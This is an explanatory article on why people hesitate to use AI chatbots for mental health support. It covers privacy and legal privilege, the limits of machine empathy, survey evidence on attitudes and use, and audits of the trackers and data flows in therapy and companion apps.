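# Why people hesitate to use AI for mental health and emotional support: privacy and the limits of machine empathy

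## AI emotional support and the two doubts about it

AI emotional support is any use of an AI system to talk through feelings, distress or a mental health problem, whether or not the system was built for that. Nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI this way, according to survey figures in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Many other people are unwilling to, and some who do have misgivings.

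In an ordinary case, a woman whose mother died three weeks ago cannot sleep. It is past one in the morning, her friends are in bed, and ChatGPT is still open on her phone because she used it that afternoon to help word a letter to the bank. She types that she was abroad when her mother went into hospital, that she chose not to fly home until the weekend, and that she has told nobody, but she hesitates before sending the message.

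Two doubts might have stopped her. She may have wondered who else could read the message, such as the company's staff, a hacker, a court, or an authority in a country where the company keeps its servers. Or she may have expected a kind answer but doubted that it could help her, coming from something that never had a mother. These doubts are separate. A model running entirely on her own laptop would resolve most of the worry about privacy but not the one about empathy. If she confided instead in an aunt who loved her mother but can't keep a secret, her worry would be privacy.

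People hesitate when a doubt about the AI leads them to refuse to use it, delay using it, or limit what they tell it. The woman might delete the message, leave it until morning, or send it without the part about the weekend. A delay because she fell asleep would not count.

### Three kinds of tool

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, like Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The large AI companies that run these systems do not sell them as therapy, but people bring their troubles to them anyway, often in the middle of something else. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that users disclose distress to a chatbot they already have for writing or everyday questions, without having chosen a mental health service. The bereaved woman had ChatGPT open because of the bank and never decided to seek help from a machine.

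A therapy chatbot is designed and offered for mental health support. In a randomised trial with young adults, Woebot delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on the thoughts and habits that keep distress going. Wysa combines conversation with set exercises. Therabot, a newer system, generates its replies freely using a model that experts tuned, and it has been tested as a treatment in a randomised trial. Despite the name "therapy chatbot", *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes Woebot and Wysa as self-help tools that sit alongside other care, and makers have a legal reason to keep to that description. In the United States, a company that claims its chatbot can diagnose, treat or cure a disorder must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and that it works. Makers who offer help with "stress" or "well-being" avoid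 this requirement. Wright (2025), in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, told an FDA committee in November 2025 that the American Psychological Association knew of no AI chatbot cleared to make such medical claims, though it expected some soon.

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer an ongoing personal relationship with a chatbot character. The number of active apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). Users confide in these characters and turn to them when lonely, but the apps have no therapeutic framework or clinical oversight, as *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* points out.

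The categories of chatbot overlap, and sources separate them differently. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) defines a companion by its relational purpose, since assistants and companions increasingly run on the same technology and people use each for the other's job. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) sorts by what the maker claims, and so groups Character.AI with ChatGPT because neither company claims to address mental health. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a generative chatbot that holds therapy-like conversations is a "mental health chatbot" if its supplier represents that it can provide therapy or help manage a condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) instead defines a companion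 chatbot as one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, with an exception for bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. Under that definition, a general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users is arguably a companion too, whatever its maker calls it. The legal protection for what a user tells the same product can therefore depend on which state the user is in and how the company advertises it.

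The reply also depends on the tool. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since superseded, with Character.AI and Replika. When users disclosed inner distress, GPT-4.1's estimated probability of offering practical support was 25 percentage points higher than Character.AI's and 30 points higher than Replika's. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. The differences disappeared when users asked outright for help. The woman with her thumb over the button has not asked for anything, so she would probably get suggestions from GPT-4.1 and a question from Replika.

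### Where the sympathetic words come from

The newer chatbots of all three kinds rest on a large language model, a program that has extracted statistical patterns from a vast amount of human writing. Given the woman's message, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, selects one, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Its training text includes many people consoling each other, so the probable replies to a message about a dead mother and a delayed flight resemble what people write to console someone, such as that she could not have known or that guilt often comes with grief. Companies then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which tends to make the tone warmer and more even. Mark Thornton, a Dartmouth College psychologist interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science, compares the result to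 the average of a crowd's guesses at a cow's weight, which is more accurate than most of the individual guesses because their errors cancel out. He thinks users are receiving a synthesis of human empathy that is not superhuman in quality.

This account explains where the words come from, but does not by itself settle whether the model feels anything while producing them. The Association for Psychological Science states flatly that language models have no emotions and do not care whether a user suffers. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American chatbot users and expressly declined to judge the matter. Leaving the question open does little harm to the study of hesitation, because people's willingness to confide depends on what they believe about the machine. Researchers can measure perceived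 empathy, which is how empathic the recipient or another rater finds a reply, regardless of what produced it.

### Understanding, emotional sharing and caring

The psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science that, with empathy, "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." Researchers agree more about its parts. In their summary of the research literature, Cao and colleagues list three, whose technical names have plain equivalents.

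Understanding, or cognitive empathy, is grasping what another person thinks and feels. A friend who understands the bereaved woman might tell her, "You keep going over that weekend because it was the one thing you had a choice about." Emotional sharing, or affective empathy, is feeling something that matches the other person's emotion. A friend who shares her grief might say, "I read your message on the bus and I cried." Caring, or motivational empathy, is real concern for the other person and a wish to help. A friend who cares might say, "I don't want you to be alone with this tonight, so I'm coming over."

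A chatbot can write all three sentences. The woman can check the one about the weekend against her own experience, and its accuracy doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The other two are about the speaker. If nobody cried on the bus, that sentence is false, and the offer to come over means nothing if the speaker can't come or doesn't care whether she is alone. This is why doubts about machine empathy tend to be about whether a chatbot can share feelings or care, and why someone can have those doubts while accepting that chatbots are perceptive.

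Studies often blur these parts. Davis and co-authors warn of a "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name, which is an easy mistake to make with "empathy". When raters score AI replies as more empathic than doctors' replies, they may be judging mostly how well the replies show understanding. Such a finding does not contradict a person who says that a machine cannot care about her. Ordinary usage is even looser. The users Cao and colleagues interviewed named five components of empathy, two of which, expressing and helping, are actions rather than thoughts or feelings.

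### Privacy, confidentiality and privilege

People who say they worry about "privacy" with a chatbot may mean any of three things, and a company can offer one without the others.

Privacy here means control over information about oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* cautions that there is no agreed definition, but this one goes back to an 1890 essay by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. Germany's constitutional court made it more precise in 1983, reasoning that people who cannot tell who knows what about them are less free to plan and decide for themselves. On this view, the woman already has a privacy problem if she cannot find out where her message would go, even if nobody ever reads it.

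Confidentiality is the duty not to pass on what another person discloses. Therapists take on this duty with their licence, and they can lose the licence for breaking it. An AI company's promise of secrecy is usually part of its terms of service, which the company can change, as Robbins stresses in *Against an AI Privilege*. A therapist's duty also has exceptions, because licensed providers must report certain dangers to the patient or to others, as the American Psychological Association notes.

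Privilege, a legal rule that keeps certain confidential conversations out of court, is narrower. The leading American case on privilege in therapy is the Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed Ricky Allen in 1991 and afterwards had about fifty counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. Allen's estate sued and demanded the social worker's notes. Redmond and the social worker refused to hand over their contents, the trial judge told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond, and the jury awarded the estate $545,000. The Supreme Court held that the conversations were privileged. It reasoned that patients must speak frankly for therapy to work, and that "the mere possibility of disclosure" may prevent the trust that treatment depends on. It also refused to let judges decide case by case whether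 the privilege applied, because patients could then never predict whether their words would be protected.

A second case shows that a psychiatrist can properly break confidentiality and yet privilege can still bar her from testifying about what the patient told her. *Privilege and Privileged Communication* (Hegblom, Ahmed, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Gene Chase, who showed his psychiatrist a list of people he had thought of killing, including two FBI agents. Her lawyer advised her that she had a duty to warn them, so she broke confidentiality to do so. Prosecutors then had her testify against Chase, but an appeals court later ruled that this testimony violated his privilege.

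Neither protection comes automatically with a chatbot. *Person is Having Convo with an AI* recounts a warning from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that people who use ChatGPT as a therapist have no legal confidentiality. In June 2025 Altman suggested an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* covers the debate that followed. Robbins, a law professor, opposes the idea. Robbins argues that privilege protects relationships, and that because a chatbot has no licence to lose and no professional duty to anyone, a privilege would mostly shield AI companies from scrutiny. Robbins prefers statutes that limit what companies may keep and share, with access for courts in narrow circumstances.

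The legal argument depends partly on a factual question: whether people stay silent when what they say could be disclosed. The Supreme Court assumed that they do. Robbins replies that chatbot users already tell sensitive things to services with no privilege, so it is speculative that a privilege would make them more candid. Both could be right about different people, and legal scholarship cannot settle the question without evidence on what people do when they worry about who is listening.

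### Attitude, intention and behaviour

This evidence is of three kinds. An attitude is how a person feels about something, so the woman may think it a bit shameful to grieve to a chatbot. An intention is what she plans to do, such as never telling it anything about her family. Behaviour is what she actually does at one in the morning. Studies of hesitation measure all three, and people often quote one as if it were another. A survey that asks whether respondents would feel comfortable telling a chatbot about depression measures an attitude, so a newspaper that reports the result as people refusing AI therapy is wrongly making a claim about behaviour. Commentators make the reverse mistake when they treat heavy use as proof of trust, since someone can use a chatbot every night and dislike doing it.

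Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had used a chatbot and had felt some empathy from it, to try to get answers based on actual use. That helps, but it leaves out anyone who had refused to use one at all.

*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intend and what they later do, across 422 studies of many kinds of behaviour. That is a large correlation for psychology, but it leaves more than two thirds of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Experiments are a harder test of the link between intention and behaviour. Their results are usually given as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual scores. For example, if people rate a reply 5.0 on average when they think a human wrote it and 4.5 when they think an AI did, and the standard deviation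 is 1, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In an earlier paper, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. Intentions changed by a d of 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

Most of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who intend to act but don't. In one study that Sheeran and Webb review, patients who worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even when they firmly intended to go. None of this work concerned chatbots, and applying it to them takes some care because hesitant users often intend to hold something back. But habit weakens the effect of intentions on behaviour, and many people open a chatbot daily out of habit, so those who resolve not to discuss family matters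 with it may find this harder than their survey answers suggest.

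## How many people hesitate and the reasons they give

Between 22 and 28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked a nationally representative sample of 3,488 US adults whether AI chatbots do more to help or more to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 39% chose "hurt" for loneliness and 19% chose "help". The split was 36% to 17% for depression and 29% to 22% for stress. Another 27% were not sure about loneliness, 33% about depression and 31% about stress, where "not sure" was the most common answer.

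These answers show attitudes towards other people's use. Someone can think chatbots are bad for lonely people and still confide in one, because she doesn't consider herself lonely or thinks she can handle it. It's also possible to believe that chatbots help many people but never want to use one. The question also leaves the type of harm open. A respondent who had read about a chatbot user's suicide could answer "hurt" without worrying about privacy or doubting machine empathy.

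Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, yet they are the most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people. This is partly because young adults are more likely to have an opinion at all. The last column below includes only people who chose "hurt" or "help".

| Age | Hurt | Help | Not sure | "Hurt" among those who took a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
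| 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |

More young adults than older people think chatbots do harm, but this doesn't mean older people are more relaxed about them. Among people who took a side, the over-65s were the most negative about chatbots' effect on loneliness. The gap was wider on depression, where 80% of the over-65s and 64% of the under-30s who took a side chose "hurt".

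### Whether people would use a chatbot themselves

A YouGov survey of UK adults put the question more directly, and 59% said they would never use an AI chatbot to talk about their mental health, according to Gifford (2026), in *Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?*. Of all the figures here, this comes closest to a count of people who refuse outright. But Counselling Directory, which commissioned the survey, lists therapists, and therapists stand to lose clients to chatbots. YouGov is an established pollster, so I would not suspect the counting

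 so much as the choice and wording of the questions, and Gifford gives neither the full wording nor the number of people surveyed. "Never" is also a strong word for a stated intention, and people often act against their intentions. The same survey gives little sign that people who refuse a chatbot see a therapist instead. Only 7% of respondents said they turn to a therapist or counsellor when they feel low, while 24% deal with things alone.

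The largest international survey asked a milder question. In July and August 2023, the Saudi cultural centre Ithra and the consultancy PSB Insights asked 35,018 adult internet users in 35 countries how far they agreed, on a four-point scale, that they would use an AI service such as a chatbot "to talk through a minor mental health challenge". *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,994 of the responses and compared this with three other uses of AI in the survey. People were most willing to accept an AI companion, followed by a mental health adviser, a teacher for their child and a doctor. Willingness differed between countries by almost 30 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for psychological differences such as anxiety, loneliness and trust in online information.

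The companion result may not reflect openness to emotional support, because the statement was about an AI companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks", and a person who wanted help with a shopping list could agree with it. The mental health statement is closer to AI emotional support, but the word "minor" probably made it easier to accept. A second paper from the same data, by Liebherr and colleagues in *Telematics and Informatics*, links willingness to people's sense of competence and autonomy. They told Dolan (2026), in *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion*, that saying yes to a hypothetical AI is not the same as using one when a real decision comes up. The answers also date from 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

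In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues compared how people feel about seeking help from AI and from human professionals. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel, with an invitation that did not mention AI. Half imagined having a mental health concern and half imagined having suicidal thoughts. Each person rated seeking help from a human professional and from AI on nine pairs of adjectives, such as "useless" and "useful". Human professionals scored much higher, with a Cohen's d of 1.20 for a mental health concern and 1.36 for suicidal thoughts. People who strongly prefer a professional may still use AI when no professional is available.

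The Pew survey's privacy question went only to people who already use chatbots for health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 29% of these users said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. These users make up only 34% of adults, so the results leave out anyone whose worries had kept them from starting. The question also covered health information in general, and a person may be happy to share a cholesterol result but not the story of a bereavement. Embarrassment can also lead people to use chatbots, and 18% of all adults said they use them to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about.

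In early 2026, Ipsos BVA surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland for the French privacy regulator CNIL and the insurer Groupe VYV. Barbier and Marchandon reported for Reuters that 51% found it easy to talk to a chatbot about their mental health or other personal matters. Chatbots ranked about level with healthcare professionals (49%) and ahead of psychologists (37%), but behind friends (68%) and parents (61%). Some of those who did not call it easy may have had doubts about AI, while others may find such things hard to discuss with anyone.

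### How many people use it

Surveys of use seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measure different things. Ueda and colleagues asked people how many days in a typical week they use generative AI or chatbots "to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns", and 35% said at least one. Respondents had been told that such concerns could include ordinary personal difficulties. The researchers warn that a paid online panel may include unusually keen internet users, so the figure is not a national estimate.

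Use was mostly light. Two thirds of these users turned to AI on one or two days a week, and only 5.5% of the whole sample were heavy users. When respondents could choose up to three sources they usually turn to, 60% chose family, 58% friends, 19% general AI tools and 6% mental health chatbots. Many people evidently use AI this way without thinking of it as somewhere they go for help.

Three reports from November 2026 show how much the choice of population matters:

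- Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, covers a study of adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health.
- Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) covers research from the University of Bath on students.
- Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, covers a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England. Only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those also got help elsewhere.

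The English figure is far below the European one. Nearly half of the young people in the European sample had used a chatbot to discuss intimate or personal matters, which is a broader category than mental health support. A 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT what to do about a friend who has stopped speaking to her has discussed a personal matter, but she might not call it mental health support. The European sample also included people in their twenties.

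The other 97.3% of English students cannot be counted as hesitant either, because a question about use does not measure doubts about AI. Many will have had nothing they wanted help with, and others will have talked to a friend without considering a chatbot.

### The reasons people give

The most informative evidence on reasons is from before ChatGPT. In *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation* (2022), Ma, O'Riordan and colleagues studied Lifeline, Australia's national crisis line, in 2019 and 2020. They interviewed a representative sample of 1,300 adults by telephone and surveyed 553 people online who had contacted Lifeline before. The interviewers explained that a real person always answers, and that automation might in future help counsellors, for example by monitoring callers' distress. They then asked whether such automation would make people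 more likely to use Lifeline, less likely, or make no difference. About half of each sample said less likely.

The researchers asked those people to explain why in their own words. The most common reason by far was wanting to speak to a real person, which appeared in roughly 430 of 595 replies from the general public and 126 of 200 from past callers. Privacy came second, far behind, followed by doubts that the technology would work.

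Most of these people were objecting to a robot answering the phone, which Lifeline had not proposed. The question described a tool to assist human counsellors. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to the actual plan, though it shows how readily people take "automation" to mean losing the human. The question's wording may also have influenced the reasons people gave. It mentioned the real person on the line, which could have prompted people to defend that feature. But it also mentioned collecting information about callers, which should have brought privacy to mind, and far fewer people raised privacy.

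In the YouGov survey for Counselling Directory, about half of the adults gave a lack of empathy as a reason to hesitate over AI, and 47% preferred to talk to a person. Respondents probably ticked these reasons from a list, which can suggest worries they would not have thought of themselves and leaves out any that its writer missed. People who post about chatbots on Reddit choose their own topics, and Drexel University (2026) found that they worry about emotional dependence, misinformation and relying on the tools too much. But most people who post about using AI support have already decided to try it.

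In three smaller studies, patients and clients explained their reasons at more length. *I Don’t Trust AI* (Bates, Antor and colleagues, 2026) draws on written answers from 14 students at a university in the American Midwest who had recently had counselling. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2024 interviews with 24 adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition of intrusive thoughts and repetitive behaviour. *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health* (Lee, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 29 patients with anxiety, held between December 2022 and February 2023, just weeks after ChatGPT's release. Some of Lee's co-authors worked for a digital therapy company, and only 29 of 784 potentially eligible patients completed the study.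 Samples like these can identify people's reasons but can't show how common each one is.

#### Missing human contact

Jake, one of the counselling clients, wrote, "It's not a real person, so you're not gonna see real empathy." One of the anxiety patients also said that a chatbot isn't a real person who can feel. A past Lifeline caller said they already switch off when a human counsellor sounds scripted, and expected an AI to have that effect all the time. Other Lifeline respondents doubted that a computer would understand how they felt. A chatbot that understood them well might win over these respondents, but it would not address Jake's objection that it isn't a real person.

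Some people with OCD valued contact with a clinician because it reassured them. One described feeling relieved during a flare-up when an expert who had treated other people told them that their symptoms did not mean they were insane.

 

Mokhtar and colleagues point out that seeking reassurance is a feature of OCD, and that too much reassurance can prolong it. What these patients valued in a clinician may therefore reflect the disorder as well as a general human need. A chatbot that offers reassurance at any hour could appeal to these patients and be bad for them.

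#### Privacy

Emily, another counselling client, did not want "my personal experiences and emotions being documented into a database". Ava worried that what she told her counsellor would no longer stay private if an AI was present. One of the anxiety patients imagined a hacker leaking what she had said at her lowest moments, and another asked, "where does this go, who is monitoring this?"

Some of the people with OCD compared AI with their clinicians. One trusted healthcare providers to follow HIPAA, the American health privacy law, but did not know how to trust an AI to protect information as well as a doctor would. Mokhtar and colleagues distinguish this worry about privacy from discomfort with exposing intimate thoughts to something that isn't human, which encryption would not relieve even if it settled the privacy worry. People who tell a pollster that they are uncomfortable sharing information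 with a chatbot could mean either.

#### Accuracy

People with OCD had particular reasons to fear a wrong answer. One said that treating OCD as ordinary anxiety makes it much worse. Another had suffered rare side effects from every medication and wanted a human who knew that history to adjust the doses. A third had caught an AI misattributing quotations and said "you can't see through that unless you know already". This is a serious problem for someone in distress, who may be unable to check the advice.

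Chris, a counselling client, complained that AI "can't even do a basic math problem". That complaint quickly became outdated, and much of the other evidence on accuracy also concerns older systems. Several of Lee's patients were judging AI by the customer service bots of shops and banks. Accuracy is the objection that better technology could most clearly remove, and some people said so. Alex, another counselling client, thought AI should never engage with clients but conceded that a wide and deep body of research would make Alex slightly more positive.

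Almost all the counselling clients, however, wanted a trained human to handle crises. Emma's reason was that AI is "good at following protocol, not adapting to the situation". Better test scores might not persuade her, because she attributed the danger to AI's "lack of human ability".

#### Distrust of institutions

Ethan, a counselling client, wrote, "I trust AI about as much as I trust the government." A better privacy policy would not do much to address his distrust, because he would have to trust whoever wrote it. One past Lifeline caller feared that software which detected distress could bring the police or an ambulance when the caller only wanted someone to listen. A woman in the community sample thought that biased systems and leaked records would most harm marginalised people, who rely on such services.

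People can distrust AI companies and still trust their chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed about 1,058 people in 70 countries and found that half trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, while fewer trusted the companies that build chatbots. Someone who trusts the chatbot but not the company might confide freely until, for example, a news story about a data leak reminded them of the company behind it.

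Few of the people in these studies rejected AI altogether. Alex was happy for it to handle scheduling and invoices. One person with OCD disliked the idea of an AI therapist but wanted software that could spot the early signs of mania. Most of the anxiety patients saw some promise in AI therapy, particularly for people who cannot get care, and most also wanted a human involved. But Olivia said she would stop seeing a counsellor who used AI in or around her sessions. These views were mostly about AI within professional care, so they may not apply to someone using ChatGPT at home.

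### Who hesitates more

Outright refusal rises with age. In the UK survey, 73% of people aged 55 and over said they would never talk to a chatbot about their mental health, compared with 59% of all adults. In the Lifeline study, the odds of being put off by automation were 66% higher among people aged 55 and over than among those under 35. Age was the only characteristic that clearly mattered in that study, but even combined with gender, living alone and five other factors, it explained less than 3% of the variation in people's answers.

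But use does not fall steadily with age. Among Ueda's respondents, people in their thirties had about 40% higher odds of using AI for mental health than those aged 18 to 29. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that use peaked between ages 25 and 44. About 45% of its respondents aged 35 to 44 used AI for emotional support, compared with 29% overall. Socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor of use in that survey, and better-off people used AI more. This may reflect access and familiarity as much as doubt, since Pew found little difference by income in whether Americans think chatbots do harm.

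Ethnic differences in the Pew survey were larger. White adults were the most negative about AI's effect on loneliness, with 43% choosing "hurt" and 16% "help". Among Asian adults, 25% chose "hurt" and 37% "help", though Pew's figures for them cover only English speakers. Black adults were less negative than white adults and more often unsure. In Ueda's sample, Black respondents had about twice the odds of white respondents of using AI for mental health, after adjustment for income, symptoms and other factors. Ueda and colleagues suggest that stigma, limited access and mistrust of conventional care may push some groups towards AI, but they did not test this. If they are right, some people use AI because their alternatives are worse, and they may doubt it as much as anyone else does.

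Willingness was lowest in the Nordic and Germanic parts of Europe, higher in English-speaking countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, and higher still in the Arab, South Asian, East Asian and sub-Saharan African groups. For the everyday AI companion, agreement ranged from 32.9% in the Nordic group to 62.5% in the sub-Saharan one. Liebherr and colleagues could not establish that the questions measured the same thing in every culture, and they call the differences promising patterns rather than firm evidence. *From Chatbots to Confidants* found high enthusiasm and adoption in the UK and the US, which seems to conflict with the 59% of UK adults who say "never". Both findings could be true if the UK has many keen users and many firm refusers.

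The evidence on gender is mixed. In the 35-country survey, women were less willing than men to accept AI in each of the four roles. But Pew found at most modest gender differences in Americans' views of harm, and Ueda and colleagues found no gender difference in use.

People in distress use AI support more. In the study that Gawel covers, almost half of the severely distressed adults who use generative AI had turned to it for support. In Ueda's survey, respondents with symptoms of depression or anxiety had 71% higher odds of using it than those without. People who had seen a therapist also used it more than people who never had, so experience of human care does not seem to put people off. Distressed users may have just as many doubts as others but use it anyway because their need is stronger.

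Attitudes differ most between people who have used AI and people who have not. In Ueda's survey, AI users rated AI help far more favourably than non-users did, while the two groups felt much the same about human counsellors. Using AI may have reassured users, or people who already liked the idea may have been more likely to try it, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations. Heavy users who imagined a general mental health concern rated AI 5.6 out of 7 and human professionals 5.3, a difference that could be due to chance in a group of 56. Heavy users who imagined having suicidal thoughts still rated human professionals higher.

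## Who can see what a user tells a chatbot

One anxiety patient whom Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted to know where a chatbot conversation goes and who monitors it. Who handles the conversation depends partly on the app. The user may be using a large company's own product, such as ChatGPT, or a smaller company's mental health app that passes the user's words to a large company's model.

### Trackers on the phone

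Some information can leave a user's phone before they type anything. App developers usually add ready-made components from other companies to count users, report crashes, handle logins or show advertising. Privacy researchers call a component a tracker if it sends data about the user or the phone back to the company that made it.

Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, audited 25 Android apps for therapy, self-help and life coaching in March 2026. They searched Google Play for terms such as "therapy" and "counseling" and kept apps with at least 10,000 downloads. Ten were chatbots or companion apps, including Wysa, Woebot and Replika, and the others ranged from meditation courses to video therapy. The researchers scanned each app's code for trackers and for permissions such as microphone access. They also ran the 20 apps that didn't need an access code on a phone and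 recorded which outside companies the apps contacted. They then compared the results with each app's privacy policy. A language model extracted the policies' claims, and one author read the policies to check the model's output.

Every app contained at least one tracker that its policy did not name. The code scan found 132 trackers across the 25 apps, and the policies named only 18 of them, or 14%. Talkie, a companion app with more than ten million downloads, had 20 trackers, and its policy named none. The paper's headline figure is that 17 of the 25 apps, or 68%, left at least half of their trackers unnamed. This looks too low, because the paper's app-by-app counts give 23. The number 17 also appears in a separate calculation that covers only the 20 apps the researchers ran, so the headline figure may come from dividing that 17 by 25 instead of 20.

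An unnamed tracker may have an ordinary purpose. The two most common were Google's Firebase, which developers use for storage, notifications and other functions, and Crashlytics, which reports crashes. Privacy laws in California and Europe also let companies disclose categories of recipient instead of names, although Georgiou and colleagues argue that phrases like "service providers" are too vague to qualify. They found no evidence of malicious intent and did not show that any tracker received a conversation. They suspect that developers inherited code and reused old policies.

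Even without the conversation, an advertising tracker typically receives the phone's advertising ID and a record that someone opened the app. Because the ID is the same in every app on the phone, an advertising company can link the man's use of a therapy app to his shopping and infer that he wants help with his mental health. Facebook's tracker was in 10 of the 25 apps, and none of their policies disclosed it.

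Users can slightly limit the data that chatbot apps collect and share. When researchers signed in to Replika with a Google account, the app contacted five tracker domains, but when they signed in by email it contacted only one. Users can also refuse permissions that an app doesn't appear to need. Six apps requested access to the camera or microphone without mentioning it in their policies, and five of those had no clear use for it.

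Wysa did better than most of the apps, though its policy named only one of its three trackers. Like nearly half of the fully accessible apps, it asks new users mental health screening questions before they create an account, so people give sensitive answers before they have had much chance to find out where the answers go.

### The server and the model behind it

The man's sentence then travels to the app company's server. Encryption protects it from eavesdroppers on the way, but the company normally has to decrypt it there because the model needs readable text to compute a reply. This is the main technical difference between a chatbot and a messaging service like Signal, where only the people in the conversation have the keys to decrypt the messages.

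OpenAI runs both the ChatGPT app and the model behind it. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also gives personal data to vendors for hosting, customer service and safety support, and these vendors must follow its instructions. If another company buys OpenAI, that company can receive the data.

With a smaller app, one more company often handles the user's data. In 12 of the 25 policies that Georgiou and colleagues read, the developer disclosed that an outside AI provider processes users' data. Five of these developers named OpenAI, and one of them, the maker of the journaling app Rosebud, also named Anthropic and Groq. The other seven, including Wysa's, used only general terms such as "AI services" or "large language models", so a Wysa user doesn't know which provider's rules to look up. The researchers could not observe what passed between an app's server and a provider, so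 they don't know how much of each message a developer sends on or whether it removes names first.

The developer, not the user, decides how long the model provider may keep the text. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and it never stores them for some customers who have a "zero data retention" agreement. Anthropic has ruled out such agreements for its most capable models. In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a post on a programmers' forum, lebovic shared a company notice requiring 30 days' storage for all traffic on those models, including traffic from other companies' products. Anthropic promises to use the stored text only for safety, but a therapy app that switches to a better model may still have to accept storage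 it had avoided.

### History, memory and advertising

ChatGPT keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, so anyone who can open the man's account can read about the train. On a work account, that may include his employer, since OpenAI lets administrators of business accounts access what employees type. An employee who is hiding panic attacks from his manager would be safer with a personal account, even though OpenAI does not train on business accounts by default.

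ChatGPT can save facts about a user as "memories" for use in later chats, and deleting a chat does not delete a memory made from it (Carter, 2026, *Is ChatGPT Safe?*). If the man deleted the conversation in March, ChatGPT could still suggest avoiding busy trains in June, when he was planning a holiday with a colleague looking over his shoulder. He can view and delete memories, or turn the feature off.

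OpenAI shows advertisements to users of ChatGPT's Free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company chooses them from the topic of the current conversation, not from past chats. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), under OpenAI's European policy personalised ads also draw on earlier chats if the user consents. OpenAI said when it announced its advertising plans in January 2026 that ads would not appear near conversations about mental health. That should keep an advertisement for anxiety pills away from messages about anxiety, but it depends on software recognising the topic, and OpenAI can change the rule.

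OpenAI also advertises itself elsewhere, and shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners to do so. The Keyword reports that marketing cookies are on by default for free users. These identifiers show that someone uses ChatGPT but not what they typed, so they reveal less than the same identifiers from a therapy app. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users if that changes.

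### Human readers

AI companies automatically scan conversations for signs of danger or misuse. At OpenAI, trained staff read the conversations that the software flags, and they may report a user to the police. OpenAI says its test is an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, which a panic attack on a train would not meet. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, covers the company's first figures on these reports. The company did not say how many conversations the referrals came from or how many led to an arrest, so outsiders cannot tell how often staff read the messages of people who pose no danger.

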